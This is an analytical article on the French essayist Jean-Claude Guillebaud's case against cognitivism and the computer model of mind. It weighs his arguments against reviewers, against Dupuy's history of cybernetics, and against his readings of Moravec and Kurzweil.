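# Jean-Claude Guillebaud on machine intelligence, cognitivism and the human-machine boundary

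## Guillebaud, his book and the ideas it answers

Jean-Claude Guillebaud was a French journalist and essayist who defended what he called the principle of humanity, the conviction that all human beings share one equal and inviolable status. He believed that several movements in modern science and business were eroding that conviction, including the idea that the human mind is a kind of computer. He made his case in *Le principe d'humanité*, published in 2001, four years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

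Guillebaud was born in Algiers in 1944 and came to writing about ideas late, after working as a reporter. He wrote for the regional daily *Sud Ouest*, then for *Le Monde* and *Le Nouvel Observateur*, and in 1972 won the prix Albert-Londres, the best-known French award for reporters. He was president of Reporters Without Borders, worked as an editor, and wrote a column for the Catholic weekly *La Vie*. He died in Angoulême on 8 November 2025. He was a generalist, neither a philosopher nor a scientist by trade, and he approached his essays as a reporter, reading widely in a subject that troubled him and telling the general public what he had found and what he thought of it.

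### The book

*Le principe d'humanité* is one of several long essays Guillebaud wrote on the moral state of the West. *La Trahison des Lumières* (1995) won the Jean-Jacques Rousseau prize, *La Tyrannie du plaisir* (1998) won the Renaudot prize for essays, and *La Refondation du monde* followed in 1999. The philosopher Ryoa Chung reviewed *Le principe d'humanité* for the Québec journal *Philosophiques* in *Jean-Claude Guillebaud, Le principe d'humanité* (2002). Chung notes that Guillebaud had already begun to write in the earlier essays about the moral dangers of the "technosciences", sciences that have become hard to separate from their technical and commercial uses. Chung also notes that Guillebaud's criticism of the sexual revolution earned him the nickname "abbé Guillebaud" in some French intellectual circles.

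Seuil published the 380-page book in September 2001. The Charles Veillon Foundation's *The Prize* lists it as the winner of that year's European Essay Prize. The list begins in 1975 with Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technology whom Guillebaud liked to cite on the feeling of being swept along by a process that nobody steers. Luchterhand published a German translation by Barbara Schaden, *Das Prinzip Mensch*, in 2004. The notice in the German paper Rundschau (2004) presents the book as a warning about gene technology, globalisation and the growing virtuality of social institutions, and does not mention minds or computers.

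That omission is understandable, because machines are a small part of the book. In the first chapter, Guillebaud sets out his thesis that the unchecked growth of the technosciences, combined with the logic of a global market, opens the way to ideologies that endanger the principle of humanity. By Chung's account, three parts follow. In the first, Guillebaud attacks modern versions of naturalism and materialism that he thinks threaten whatever is irreducibly human. He begins with animals and the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that the interests of other species deserve moral weight. He then turns to cognitivism, the view that thinking is processing information by rules, as a computer does, and after that to the human body, which medicine and commerce treat as a set of parts that people can sell, replace or copy.

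The second part is about genes. It covers sociobiology, which explains social behaviour and even morality by natural selection, and the return of eugenics, including genetic screening in chapter 9. In the third part Guillebaud attacks scientism, the belief that science alone gives access to reality and can answer every question. He also accuses ethics committees of protecting the interests of scientists, and closes by calling for a renewed alliance between science and religion.

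The page numbers in Chung's review give a rough idea of how much space the book gives each subject. Guillebaud mentions Singer on page 56 and the cognitivists on page 76, and he has reached gene patents by page 105. If he discusses the computer model in one continuous section, it can hardly fill more than fifty pages.

The order is stable, though. Herder's *Jean-Claude Guillebaud*, a publisher's short biography, lists what the book opposes and places theories that liken the mind to a computer between Singer and the manipulation of embryos. Guillebaud kept the same order in *Definition of Man*, a 2002 article in English for the journal *Diogenes*, which names five boundaries that he thinks define humanity. The first four are that a human being is not an animal, a machine, a thing or a collection of organs. The fifth is that a human being is a real subject, an "I" that science has not dissolved.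 He finds the first three in the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 rules on human experiments, and in Primo Levi's writing on Auschwitz. The article discusses the machine in only one paragraph and again in its last sentence.

Guillebaud connects these subjects through reductionism, the habit of explaining a thing wholly by its parts or by a simpler level of description. A person is explained as a program, a stock of organs or a vehicle for genes. The case of animals fits this pattern badly. Singer proposes that the capacity to suffer, rather than the capacity to reason, should decide who counts morally. He does not explain humans by anything simpler. Chung thinks Guillebaud missed Singer's argument entirely.

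Chung judges the book harshly overall. Its questions are legitimate and timely, and general readers can use it as a catalogue of ethical problems. But Guillebaud relies mostly on secondary sources, reporting what various people think of Darwinism, cognitivism or Buddhism, which made some misunderstandings inevitable. He presents his opponents' positions incompletely and sometimes with plain bias. Chung finds many false analogies, appeals to authority and attacks on motives. In one example, on Chung's reading, Guillebaud claims on page 76 that all cognitivists deny consciousness and intentionality (the capacity of a thought to be about something). Many of them deny neither, so this is a serious complaint for anyone reading the book for its argument about machines.

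Chung observes that Guillebaud never systematically defines his central idea, the principle of humanity. It amounts to a duty-based idea of human dignity, rooted in Kant and in the Jewish and Christian traditions, and ultimately has something sacred about it. Readers who do not share those roots will want to know what else supports the principle.

The prize and the review need not contradict each other. The Charles Veillon Foundation describes its award as one for reflective prose and sets great store by the quality of the writing; Chung, who grants that Guillebaud writes fluently, was checking the proofs. (The foundation does also ask for an "antidogmatic" book, which is not how Chung would describe this one.)

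Guillebaud returned to the subject ten years later in *La Vie vivante* (2011), which Bertrand published in Brazil as *A Vida Viva* (2015). The book has a chapter on posthumanity, with a passage on "the age of the techno-prophets", and another that opens with strong and weak artificial intelligence. "Techno-prophet" is his term for those who expect technology to solve human problems or to replace humanity. The later book discusses them at much greater length, and its vocabulary should not be attributed to the earlier one without evidence.

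### Three revolutions at once

Guillebaud based *Le principe d'humanité* on the claim that three revolutions were happening at once, and that people more or less knew how to criticise each one separately but had not yet learned to think about them as a system. He compared the change to the Renaissance or the fall of the Roman Empire. In *le principe d'humanité (the humanity principle)*, a short and mostly friendly review for the journal *Foresight*, Jacques Richardson (2002) compares it to the beginnings of agriculture 10,000 years ago and adds that the present change is moving much faster.

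The economic revolution followed the collapse of communism. As markets became global, Guillebaud feared that the power to act on a society's choices would pass from parliaments to the impersonal rules of the market. Richardson reports three responses that Guillebaud considers: a return to national sovereignty, stronger regional blocs such as an enlarged European Union, and leaving the world to the markets. Guillebaud expects each to fail on its own and sees a realistic chance only in some combination.

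Guillebaud thought the digital revolution went beyond the spread of computers, because networks were unsettling ideas as basic as space and time. He described cyberspace as a new continent to which most human activities were moving before anyone had learned to civilise it. Richardson illustrates the point with Moore's law, the observation that computing capacity doubles about every eighteen months. Richardson thought this period might already have shrunk to nine months. The third revolution, in genetics, gave people the means to intervene in their own species, and so raised doubts about reproduction and about what a living being is. Richardson says Guillebaud also warned that its promoters were overselling the new biotechnologies.

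His examples of the three acting together are the best part of this. Guillebaud argues that an ethics committee may deliberate about human cloning, but if a market for clones appears, somebody will make them whatever the committee recommends. In another example, French legislators were slowly revising their rules on donors while anyone with an internet connection could order sperm from a Californian company, ask for a photograph of the donor, and pay a price that varied with the donor's IQ. Here genetics supplies the product, the internet carries the order across the border, and the market sets the price on intelligence. A critic who looked at only one of the three would miss how the law had lost control.

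It is less clear how this frame bears on the question of the mind. Richardson's account of the digital revolution covers the new continent and the speed and capacity of computers, but leaves out the computer model of thought. Scientists proposed that model in the middle of the twentieth century, before the upheaval Guillebaud describes, and its truth does not depend on what markets do. The three revolutions may help explain why so many people found it natural to compare the mind to a computer by 2001, when they were doing more and more of their work through computers, but Guillebaud needed a separate argument to show that the comparison is wrong.

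### The ideas he was answering

Guillebaud wrote for readers who had met most of these ideas in newspapers, and he tends not to distinguish between them. In the *Diogenes* article he moves from "the cognitive sciences" to "cognitivism" within two sentences, but cognitivism is only one position within cognitive science. The field took shape in the 1950s as the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers, who disagree about a great deal, including whether the brain works like a computer.

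Cybernetics came earlier; Norbert Wiener coined the word in 1947 for a science of control and communication that would describe animals and machines in the same terms. Its main idea was feedback. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. The cyberneticians proposed that a hand reaching for a glass works the same way, with the eyes tracking the remaining distance. Havelange, discussing Jean-Pierre Dupuy's history of the movement, reports his remark that the name was awkward. It derives from steering and command, whereas at least the later cyberneticians wanted to explain how some systems govern themselves.

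The computer model of the mind also comes from the logic of the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to turn statements of logic into arithmetic. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time from a tape and follows a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move next. Turing proposed that anything a person can calculate by a fixed procedure, such a machine can calculate too. This made it possible to ask whether *all* thinking might be such a procedure.

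Cognitivists answer yes, or nearly. Suppose someone believes it is raining, believes that rain soaks people without umbrellas, and wants to stay dry. On the cognitivist account, the brain holds something like a sentence for each of these and applies rules to them until it decides to take the umbrella. The rules depend only on the form of these inner symbols, not on their meaning, so a machine could follow them just as well.

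Functionalism is the thesis that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever material carries them out. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Functionalism therefore allows for the possibility of machine minds. It does not require cognitivism, because something other than the manipulation of symbols by rules might play the role.

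The connectionists offered one candidate. They build models from networks of simple units that add up the signals they receive and pass a signal on. The network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, and nobody writes a rule into it for recognising a face or forming a past tense. Connectionism came back into favour in the 1980s as a rival to cognitivism, and the neural networks of today's artificial intelligence descend from it. This complicates Guillebaud's case. As Chung reports the charge, cognitivists reduce human reason to purely mechanical explanations and subject it to the model of the computer. A connectionist might escape part of the second complaint by giving up explicit rules, but the first would still apply in full, since a network of units is as mechanical as a table of instructions.

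The cyberculture of the 1990s was more an optimistic mood than a theory. Writers, programmers and artists around the early web hoped that networks would pool human intelligence, weaken the hold of governments and free people from some of the limits of the body. A few went further, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected that a person's mind could one day move from the brain to a computer, a proposal now called mind uploading. This would require something like functionalism to be true, because a mind could move to a computer only if it didn't depend on the brain's particular material. Guillebaud distrusted this mood but was partly influenced by it. He pictured cyberspace as a new continent, as the enthusiasts did, but without their optimism.

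Guillebaud ends the *Diogenes* article by asking how people who believe that man is nothing more than a computer will explain why it is worse to kill a man than to switch off a computer. This raises two separate questions, whether thought is computation and whether human dignity depends on the answer. Guillebaud assumes that it does, but that assumption needs its own defence. Someone could accept the computer model and still think killing a man is far worse than switching off a computer, for example because the man can suffer or because he loses the years he would have had.

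## Cognitivism and Guillebaud's case against it

Cognitivists have a better argument for the computer model of the mind than readers of Guillebaud would guess. Knowing that argument makes his objections easier to judge.

### From Turing's machine to the mind

Each of the machines Turing described in a 1936 paper follows its own table of rules, so a different calculation needs a different machine. In the same paper, he proved that one machine can do the work of all the others. This universal machine reads another machine's table from its own tape and imitates that machine step by step. An ordinary computer is close to a universal machine with a limited tape, which is why one laptop can play chess and lay out a page.

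Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, use a pocket calculator to explain the idea that connects computation to the mind. When someone presses 3, + and 5, the display shows 8. Only electric current flows inside, but the engineers arranged the circuits so that the answer is correct when a person reads the marks as numbers. A physical process can therefore be consistent with the meaning of symbols even though nothing in the process depends on that meaning.

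Cognitivists think reasoning works the same way. Logicians had already shown that the validity of many arguments depends on their form alone. If physical processes in the brain turn some inner sentences into others by following the forms of valid arguments, then matter can reason without a little person inside the head to read the sentences. Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to defend this view, thought it was strongly supported by the lack of any other good explanation of how a physical thing could reason.

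But the fact that a computer can carry out any formal procedure does not show that the mind is one. A computer can also simulate a storm, and a storm is not a formal procedure. Havelange (1995), in *Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Aux origines des sciences cognitives*, reviews a history of the field by the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and reports one argument for linking the mind to the computer. Theorists defined the mind by its capacity to make models. The universal machine can model every other machine, so it looked like the natural model of the mind. This argument depends almost entirely on its definition of the mind.

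In a 1988 paper, Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They took this as evidence that thoughts have parts, like sentences, which the thinker can rearrange by rule. This would also explain how a finite brain can have an endless supply of new thoughts. They granted that their opponents, the connectionists, could train a network to have both thoughts about John and Mary. But they argued that someone could just as easily build a network with only one of them, so connectionism did not explain why people always have both. Connectionists replied that a network might learn the pattern from enough examples. Today's language models, which are neural networks, handle such sentences with ease. This is good evidence that networks can learn the pattern, but it doesn't show that humans learn it the same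 way.

If thinking is a procedure, the material that carries it out doesn't matter, because the rules specify which symbol follows which, not what the symbols are made of. This idea is the basis of functionalism, and according to Havelange, Dupuy traces it to the neurologist Warren McCulloch in the 1940s. It implies that a thought worked out in silicon would be a real thought, just as a sum worked out on brass wheels is a real sum. Much of the dispute with Guillebaud is about whether thoughts are like sums in this way.

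### Guillebaud's argument

Guillebaud spread his argument over sixteen years of books, talks and articles. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. Scientists find the computer useful as a model of the mind, and then take the model for what the mind is.
2. Consciousness becomes a by-product of neural connections.
3. No difference in kind remains between humans and machines.
4. The word "human" loses its definition, and human rights no longer have a clear subject.

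Guillebaud was already accusing cognitivists of confusing the model with the mind in 2001. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September, he gave a lecture in Québec that condensed his book *Le principe d'humanité*. In *Un pari sur l'humain*, a review of the printed lecture, Garand (2005) reports that Guillebaud complained of scientists and cognitivists who equate the brain with a computer and are convinced that computers will overtake brains and even write poems and compose music. According to Chung, Guillebaud considered this view an unacceptable theft of human freedom in the book, because it makes the mind a thing whose behaviour is fixed in advance.

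Guillebaud's clearest statement about consciousness comes later, in *Techno-prophètes ou savants fous ?* (2017). He writes that transhumanists see what people used to call consciousness, spirit or soul as nothing more than a random and shifting effect of a network of neural connections. In their view, fear, depression and affection come from changing mixtures of substances such as serotonin. He also attributes to them the claim that science has erased the boundaries between humans and machines, animals and even inert matter. Most of this passage comes almost word for word from his 2011 book, *La Vie vivante*.

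Guillebaud's worry about the definition of the human goes back to 2001. *Les « convocations » de Jean-Claude Guillebaud* (Le Corre, 2002) quotes him asking in the book how anyone can promote human rights if "the definition of man is scientifically in question". Guillebaud (2011) blamed what he called the cybernetic interpretation of the human being as a set of information, codes and interactions. His example was Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the Center for Bits and Atoms at MIT. According to Guillebaud, Gershenfeld explains all living organisation by connectivity, with cells forming organs and people forming families and communities in one continuous series. Guillebaud wrote that the concept of man has evaporated in such a picture.

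Several thinkers could have helped Guillebaud against the cognitivists. John Searle argued that following rules for symbols is different from understanding them. Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts such as strong chess players don't work by rules at all, but rely on a feel for thousands of remembered situations. The biologist Francisco Varela tied thinking to the living body. Chung, Garand and Le Corre mention none of them in their reviews. Chung does mention psychoanalysis as an ally, which is an odd choice for a defender of freedom because, in Garand's paraphrase of the lecture, modern thinkers have used the unconscious, along with genes and social forces, to deny that human beings are free.

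### Dupuy and the Macy conferences

By the 2010s Guillebaud had a better-informed guide in Dupuy, who had worked through the proceedings of the Macy conferences, ten meetings held between 1946 and 1953 at which mathematicians, engineers, neurologists and social scientists discussed cybernetics. Guillebaud places the meetings at the Beekman hotel in New York and the Nassau Inn in Princeton, and credits Dupuy as one of the first in France to trace transhumanism directly back to them. He writes that the participants' declared aim was a general and purely physical science of the mind that would "mechanise" human beings, whose fragility they saw as the source of human troubles.

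Much of this is faithful to Dupuy. Havelange reports his view that the cyberneticians were extending physics to the mind, and that they meant to mechanise the human rather than humanise the machine. But the motive Guillebaud gives them, a wish to escape human fragility, is absent from her long account of the book. Dupuy describes a misunderstanding more than a plan. The promoters of the conferences considered themselves humanists. Most of the scientists had no idea how close they were to the philosophers who wanted to do away with the idea of a self in charge of its own thoughts, but McCulloch knew quite well where his work was leading.

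Dupuy's order of events is also awkward for Guillebaud. In 1943 McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron as a small switch that fires when enough of its inputs fire. Two such neurons feeding a third can carry out a basic operation of logic, such as "and" or "or", and a large enough network can in principle do what a Turing machine does. In 1948 John von Neumann presented his design for the modern computer, which he had developed partly from McCulloch's neurons. So the cyberneticians compared the brain with a machine that existed only in logic, rather than with an actual computer, and their model of the brain then helped to shape the computer.

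Guillebaud and Dupuy also disagree about what went wrong. Guillebaud regrets that cybernetics succeeded, while Dupuy regrets that it failed. In Havelange's summary, Dupuy thinks it missed its chances to learn from biology, psychology, phenomenology (the philosophical study of lived experience) and the social sciences. Researchers in the "second cybernetics" that followed studied networks as self-organising systems with behaviour of their own. Dupuy admires this work, partly because it made "processes without a subject" thinkable. In 2014 Guillebaud borrowed nearly the same phrase from Jacques Ellul to describe technology that runs on its own, a prospect he called terrifying. According to Dupuy, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan was among those who noticed the kinship between cybernetics and the human sciences, which makes psychoanalysis look like an even less reliable ally.

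The two men's views may have grown closer over time. In 2011 Guillebaud quoted Dupuy's remark that transhumanism is "the ideology of a world without God", and in 2018 Dupuy published a chapter titled *Cybernetics is an antihumanism*. Still, Dupuy's 1994 history supports only part of the argument Guillebaud bases on it. It shows that cyberneticians tried to explain the mind as a mechanism, but does not establish whether they were wrong to try.

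### Science and scientism

Guillebaud did not think he was attacking science. He made this clearest at a Catholic conference in 2014, in a public exchange with the engineer Pierre Giorgini, president of the Catholic University of Lille. In the published text, *La transition fulgurante* (Giorgini and Guillebaud, 2014), he says he is no technosceptic. He recalls the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond's remark that one must always remind science of its own promises, and says science must have three virtues. It must be critical, including of itself, because each generation advances by questioning what the last one assumed. It must be modest, because it is not the only way to access reality. And it must be independent of rulers and money.

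He says scientism has broken all three. Its followers are pleased with themselves and think they have an answer to everything, and investors decide what the large research programmes study. He made a similar argument in 2001 in the conclusion of *Le principe d'humanité*, which Le Corre quotes. There Guillebaud writes that people should keep their distance from "the naive closure of a way of thinking", not from scientific knowledge. He makes the same demand of religion, rejecting rigid dogma and the fear of critical reason.

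This is a sensible standard, and cognitivists meet more of it than he allows. They have faced criticism from within their own field. Connectionists challenged them in the 1980s, and Andler and Khamassi describe how the attempt to explain thought as logic over mental sentences stalled after its early successes. The cognitivists' modesty is harder to judge. The claim that thought is computation may be false, but it concerns one subject, and someone can hold it without believing that science answers every question.

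The complaint about money fits today's AI companies better than a theory of the mind, whose truth doesn't depend on who funded it. Andler and Khamassi observe that the race for supremacy has pushed the large firms towards a purely technical view of AI, with little interest in what cognitive scientists could teach them.

### Testing the steps

Many researchers use the computer only as a method. A psychologist might write a program that forgets words at the rate people do and claim only that it predicts forgetting, as a meteorologist's program predicts rain. Guillebaud's argument fails at its first step here, because she does not equate the model with the mind. Her work therefore gives her no reason to accept the conclusions he draws about consciousness, machines and the definition of the human. Someone might still reach those conclusions from brain science, but they would need separate arguments.

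Guillebaud's criticism fits Fodor and Pylyshyn better. Havelange reports that they meant the comparison between mind and computer literally, but they did so deliberately and gave reasons. A computer simulating addition actually adds, even though one simulating a storm produces no rain. If thinking is like addition, it is not a mistake to treat the model as the real thing. To refute them, Guillebaud had to show that thinking is more like a storm, and his reviewers report no such argument.

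Havelange offers an argument that Guillebaud could have used. Mathematical symbols began with meanings, and the formalists of the early twentieth century stripped those meanings out to obtain pure symbols. Formal symbols are therefore a product of people who already understand, and it is a mistake to treat them as the foundation of understanding. A cognitivist could reply that the history of notation is not the history of the brain, and that evolution may have built symbol-like states into animals long before writing existed. The dispute is unresolved, but it addresses the right question.

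The claim that consciousness becomes a by-product of neural connections doesn't follow from cognitivism. The theorists of mental symbols gave neurons only a small role. As Andler and Khamassi explain, these theorists thought that nobody could understand a chess player's thinking by studying nerve signals, just as nobody can understand a program by taking apart the chips. They also didn't regard thoughts as side effects that do nothing, because in their theory the belief that it is raining makes someone pick up an umbrella. Guillebaud also relies heavily on the words "nothing more than", but a process can be the work of a physical system and still be real, as digestion is.

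His case is stronger on the difference between humans and machines. If functionalism is true, a machine with the right organisation would have a mind in the same sense as a person, and the human-machine boundary could not rest on what each is made of. It would not follow that any existing machine has a mind. People and machines would also still differ in other respects, since humans are living bodies that grow up among other humans. But a reader who believes that having a mind makes humans different in kind from machines has good reason to see functionalism as a threat.

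Guillebaud's argument is weakest where it claims that humans lose their definition. Chemists could still say what water was after they found that it consisted of hydrogen and oxygen. Similarly, biologists can say which creatures are human without any theory of thought. If everything alive is a network, being a network won't distinguish humans from the rest, but something else may. Guillebaud's worry makes sense only if a special power of mind defines the human, and he seems unsure of this himself. Le Corre summarizes his conviction as the view that human dignity escapes all definition. If it does, it is hard to see how scientists could endanger it by unsettling a definition.

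### Neural networks and present-day AI

Dreyfus's objection to rules is strongest against programs that follow explicit rules. A neural network that has learned from millions of chess positions is closer to his picture of the expert. Guillebaud's complaint about mechanism covers networks too, and his 2017 wording, which refers to neural connections and circuits, fits them better than it fits Fodor's theory. The history also supports applying the complaint to networks, because Dupuy regards connectionism as the direct heir of McCulloch's work.

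But the complaint also applies to the brain, which is a network of neurons too. If no mechanism can have a mind, Guillebaud needs something in humans beyond the mechanism. The traditional answer is a soul separate from the body, but he rejects it and accuses the transhumanists of a new spiritualism that sets soul against body. This accusation is his most promising idea, because people who hope for mind uploading do treat the mind as something that could leave its body. To turn it into an argument, he would have had to show what a living body contributes to thought that no other material could, as Varela tried to do.

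AI has become much more capable than anything Guillebaud was discussing in 2001. Computers now match or beat people at a number of tasks that call on human intelligence, as Andler and Khamassi note, but nobody has a definition of intelligence precise enough to say which tasks, if any, they will remain unable to do. A system might, for example, prove an open conjecture in mathematics yet be unable to invent a way of training AI models as good as one that humans have found.

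Neither result would settle whether the system has a mind. The failure would be a matter of degree, and most humans could not have invented the method either. The proof would challenge the view that machines cannot do original mathematics, and the cognitivists in Guillebaud's lecture were right to expect computers that write poems. But Andler and Khamassi distinguish two aims AI researchers have had from the beginning. One is to reproduce our kind of intelligence, as a chemist synthesizes a natural substance. The other is to make a substitute that does the same job by whatever means. A correct proof could come from either. Early researchers also set aside consciousness, understanding and emotion to make progress on tasks, so success at those tasks is little evidence that a system has any of the three. To decide between Guillebaud and the functionalists, one would need to know how the systems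 produce their results and which features of a brain make it conscious.

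## How Guillebaud read Moravec, Kurzweil and Pierre Lévy

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought people could build a mind without first settling what makes a brain conscious. In *Mind Children* (1988) he proposed to estimate how much computing a brain does, wait for computers to match it, and then transfer people into them. Guillebaud found one of Moravec's remarks chilling and retold it more than once. His retellings are a good way to judge how carefully he read the people he called techno-prophets.

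### Moravec's case

Moravec began with a disappointment in his own field. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. A few years later, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to them. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec recalls that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, much worse than a six-month-old baby. He concluded that reasoning is a thin, recent addition to the brain and that most of the brain's power goes into seeing and moving.

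So Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement before sending signals to the brain, and engineers had written programs that did the same, so he could compare the two. He estimated that the retina processes about a million points of an image ten times a second, and that a program needs about a hundred calculations for each point. That makes a billion calculations a second, roughly what one supercomputer of the 1980s could do.

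Moravec considered two ratios for scaling his estimate from the retina to the whole brain: the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and about 100,000 times its volume. He chose 10,000 as a compromise, admitted that this was rash, and arrived at ten trillion calculations a second, equivalent to ten thousand supercomputers.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* he estimates that computers improve a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate a factor of ten thousand takes just under twenty-seven years, so a single top machine should have matched his figure for the brain by about 2015. This was too cautious, since supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second in the early 2000s. Graphics cards for home computers did so around 2017.

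The figure for the brain is much less certain than the forecast for the machines, since using volume alone would have made it ten times larger. A fast enough computer would also need the right program. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer said that Moravec had promised human-level robots in forty years in 1988 and was still promising them in forty years. Moravec answered "Patience" and said that fusion power now seemed only ten years away.

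Moravec imagined uploading a mind by operating on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull, measures a thin layer of brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the whole mind is running on a computer. He also suggested a slower route, in which surgeons cut the bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain and put a computer in the gap. The computer would learn to interpret the signals passing between the halves, begin to add ideas of its own, and take over more of the thinking as the brain aged.

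Moravec thought the patient would survive because a person is a pattern, the process going on in the head and body, and the rest is "mere jelly". Bodies replace most of their atoms over the years, and nobody thinks this kills people. The pattern theory goes further than functionalism, because a functionalist could agree that the computer has a mind and still deny that it is the patient's mind. If the surgeon ran the program on two computers, two people would have an equal claim to be the patient. Moravec accepted this and said they would start as the same person and then grow apart. Many philosophers take this duplication as a reason to reject the pattern theory.

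The button doesn't settle much either. John Searle imagined a patient whose experience fades while the replacement parts keep producing the words "I feel fine". Everyone watching, including Moravec's surgeon, would think the operation had succeeded.

Most of Moravec's writing, however, is about robots with minds of their own rather than transferred humans. In *After Life* he presents machines as the next stage of a process that ran from genes to learning and language, and credits late twentieth-century machines with mental lives as rich as those of insects. In *The Universal Robot* he expects robots to reach the level of reptiles first, then to learn like mammals, and to reason like humans within about half a century. AI has not followed that order. Software without a body now proves theorems, while robots still struggle with housework, a gap that had already puzzled Moravec.

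Moravec called these future robots our children because he thought we should feel about them as parents do. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) argued that human bodies are badly suited to space and that only machines will inhabit it. But in the same essay he insisted that a transplanted human mind would need a body, or a convincing illusion of one, to stay sane, and that a mind able to do without one would no longer be human. Guillebaud accused transhumanists of hating the body, but Moravec's view of it was closer to his own than he realised.

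### The dinosaur answer

Mark Dery, an American cultural critic, interviewed Moravec in 1993 and used the interview in *Escape Velocity* (1996), a book critical of the digital subcultures of the time. Lovink (1996) interviewed Dery about the book in *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism* and summed up his view of cyberculture as a story people tell each other, part myth and part escapism.

Goertzel (2000) retold the exchange in *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay on the Extropians, a Californian group who combined transhumanism with a libertarian dislike of government. Guillebaud quoted the exchange in *La Vie vivante* in 2011 and told it again, apparently from memory, in his 2014 talk.

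| Version | The question | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2000 | What are the socioeconomic implications of the robots? | They are "largely irrelevant", because people will be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. Nobody minds that the dinosaurs are extinct, and superintelligent robots will see humans as a failed experiment. |
| Guillebaud, 2011 | Won't enhancement produce a few supermen and millions of submen? | People will be left behind like part of a rocket. Nobody minds that the tyrannosaurs died out, and robots will see humans as a failed experiment. |
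| Giorgini and Guillebaud, 2014 | If you could produce 1,000 or 100,000 enhanced men, what would you do with the others? | The dinosaurs disappeared, after all. |

The question changed more than the answer did. In Goertzel's version, Moravec predicts that robots will overtake all of humanity, rich and poor, so how people share the benefits in the meantime hardly matters. In the 2014 version, Moravec has a factory for supermen and is deciding what to do with everyone else, so his reply sounds like consent to their extinction. Guillebaud's 2011 version falls between the two, because the question is already about two classes of human but the answer still mentions robots.

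It is also unclear whether Moravec ever called humanity a failed experiment. Goertzel puts that sentence outside the quotation marks, as his own summary, while Guillebaud's 2011 version has nearly the same sentence inside them. Perhaps Goertzel was paraphrasing Dery closely and Guillebaud had a fuller text, which would explain the tyrannosaurs in Guillebaud's version. Or perhaps somebody between Goertzel and Guillebaud turned a summary into a quotation.

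Guillebaud left out the remarks that would have helped him most. In Goertzel's account, Moravec adds that some humans and some cultures are already worse failures than others. When Dery objects that he wouldn't compare failed reptiles with people at the bottom of the economic ladder, Moravec replies, "But I would." The reply shows contempt for the poor, or at least a willingness to sound contemptuous, and it answers the question about inequality that Guillebaud cared about. Goertzel disliked the remark but thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

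Moravec did sometimes take economic questions seriously. When Blair asked him about robots replacing workers in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he discussed poor countries, international regulation and a pension plan that would expand in stages. In *Robot* (1999), he kept the Earth as a tame reserve for ordinary humans and sent the "Exes", humans who had remade themselves, into space. Even transhumanists found parts of that book hard to take. One of them, in a mailing-list thread called *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, quoted Moravec's promise that "the garden of earthly delights will be reserved for the meek" to support an argument about how the Exes would treat newcomers from Earth.

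Dery's book came out five years before *Le principe d'humanité*, so Guillebaud could have used the exchange in the latter, but his earliest confirmed use of it is from 2011.

### Kurzweil and the singularity

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil interested Guillebaud more than Moravec did. Kurzweil popularised the singularity, the idea that technological progress will soon become so fast, mainly through artificial intelligence, that nobody can foresee what follows. In 2011 Guillebaud explained this well, comparing the singularity to a black hole that hides whatever lies beyond it. He also correctly reported that Kurzweil expects the rate of exponential growth to increase exponentially itself.

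Guillebaud greatly understates one of Kurzweil's predictions. He writes that Kurzweil expects the changes of the twenty-first century to equal all those of the last 20,000 years. Kurzweil claimed that the century would bring 20,000 years of progress *at the rate of the year 2000*. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. Ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to about 20,000 years of progress. Kurzweil thinks progress was very slow for most of history, so the last 20,000 calendar years contain only a tiny fraction of that amount.

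He makes a worse mistake about what Kurzweil wants. To show that Kurzweil rejects every limit on remaking the species, Guillebaud quotes a "profession of faith" from what he calls Kurzweil's latest book. The speakers want to create new species, adopt human clones, replace their neurons, make love in space and live for twenty years or two centuries. Kurzweil didn't write the passage, which, apart from a few cuts, matches the *Manifeste des Mutants* almost word for word. Les Mutants signed that French text as a group, and the publisher Hache put it online in 2003. *Qui sont les transhumanistes ?* (Dubarry and Hornung, 2008) had quoted the same manifesto three years before Guillebaud's book and given the group's website as the source.

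The full text is plainly French. The group calls for a "principle of imprecaution", a joke about the precautionary principle in French law. Guillebaud doesn't quote their statement that they feel neither hatred nor contempt for people who prefer to stay as they are. Kurzweil accepted some limits. In 2005 he and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that scientists should not have published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

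Guillebaud wrote in 2017 that transhumanists propose to give up the human condition, while Kurzweil sees the same project as giving people more of what they already like about being human. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him promising that we will be funnier, sexier and better at music. The book also provides some basis for Guillebaud's word "prophet". In 2009 Kurzweil claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. In 2024 he said that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a year of life for every year that passed.

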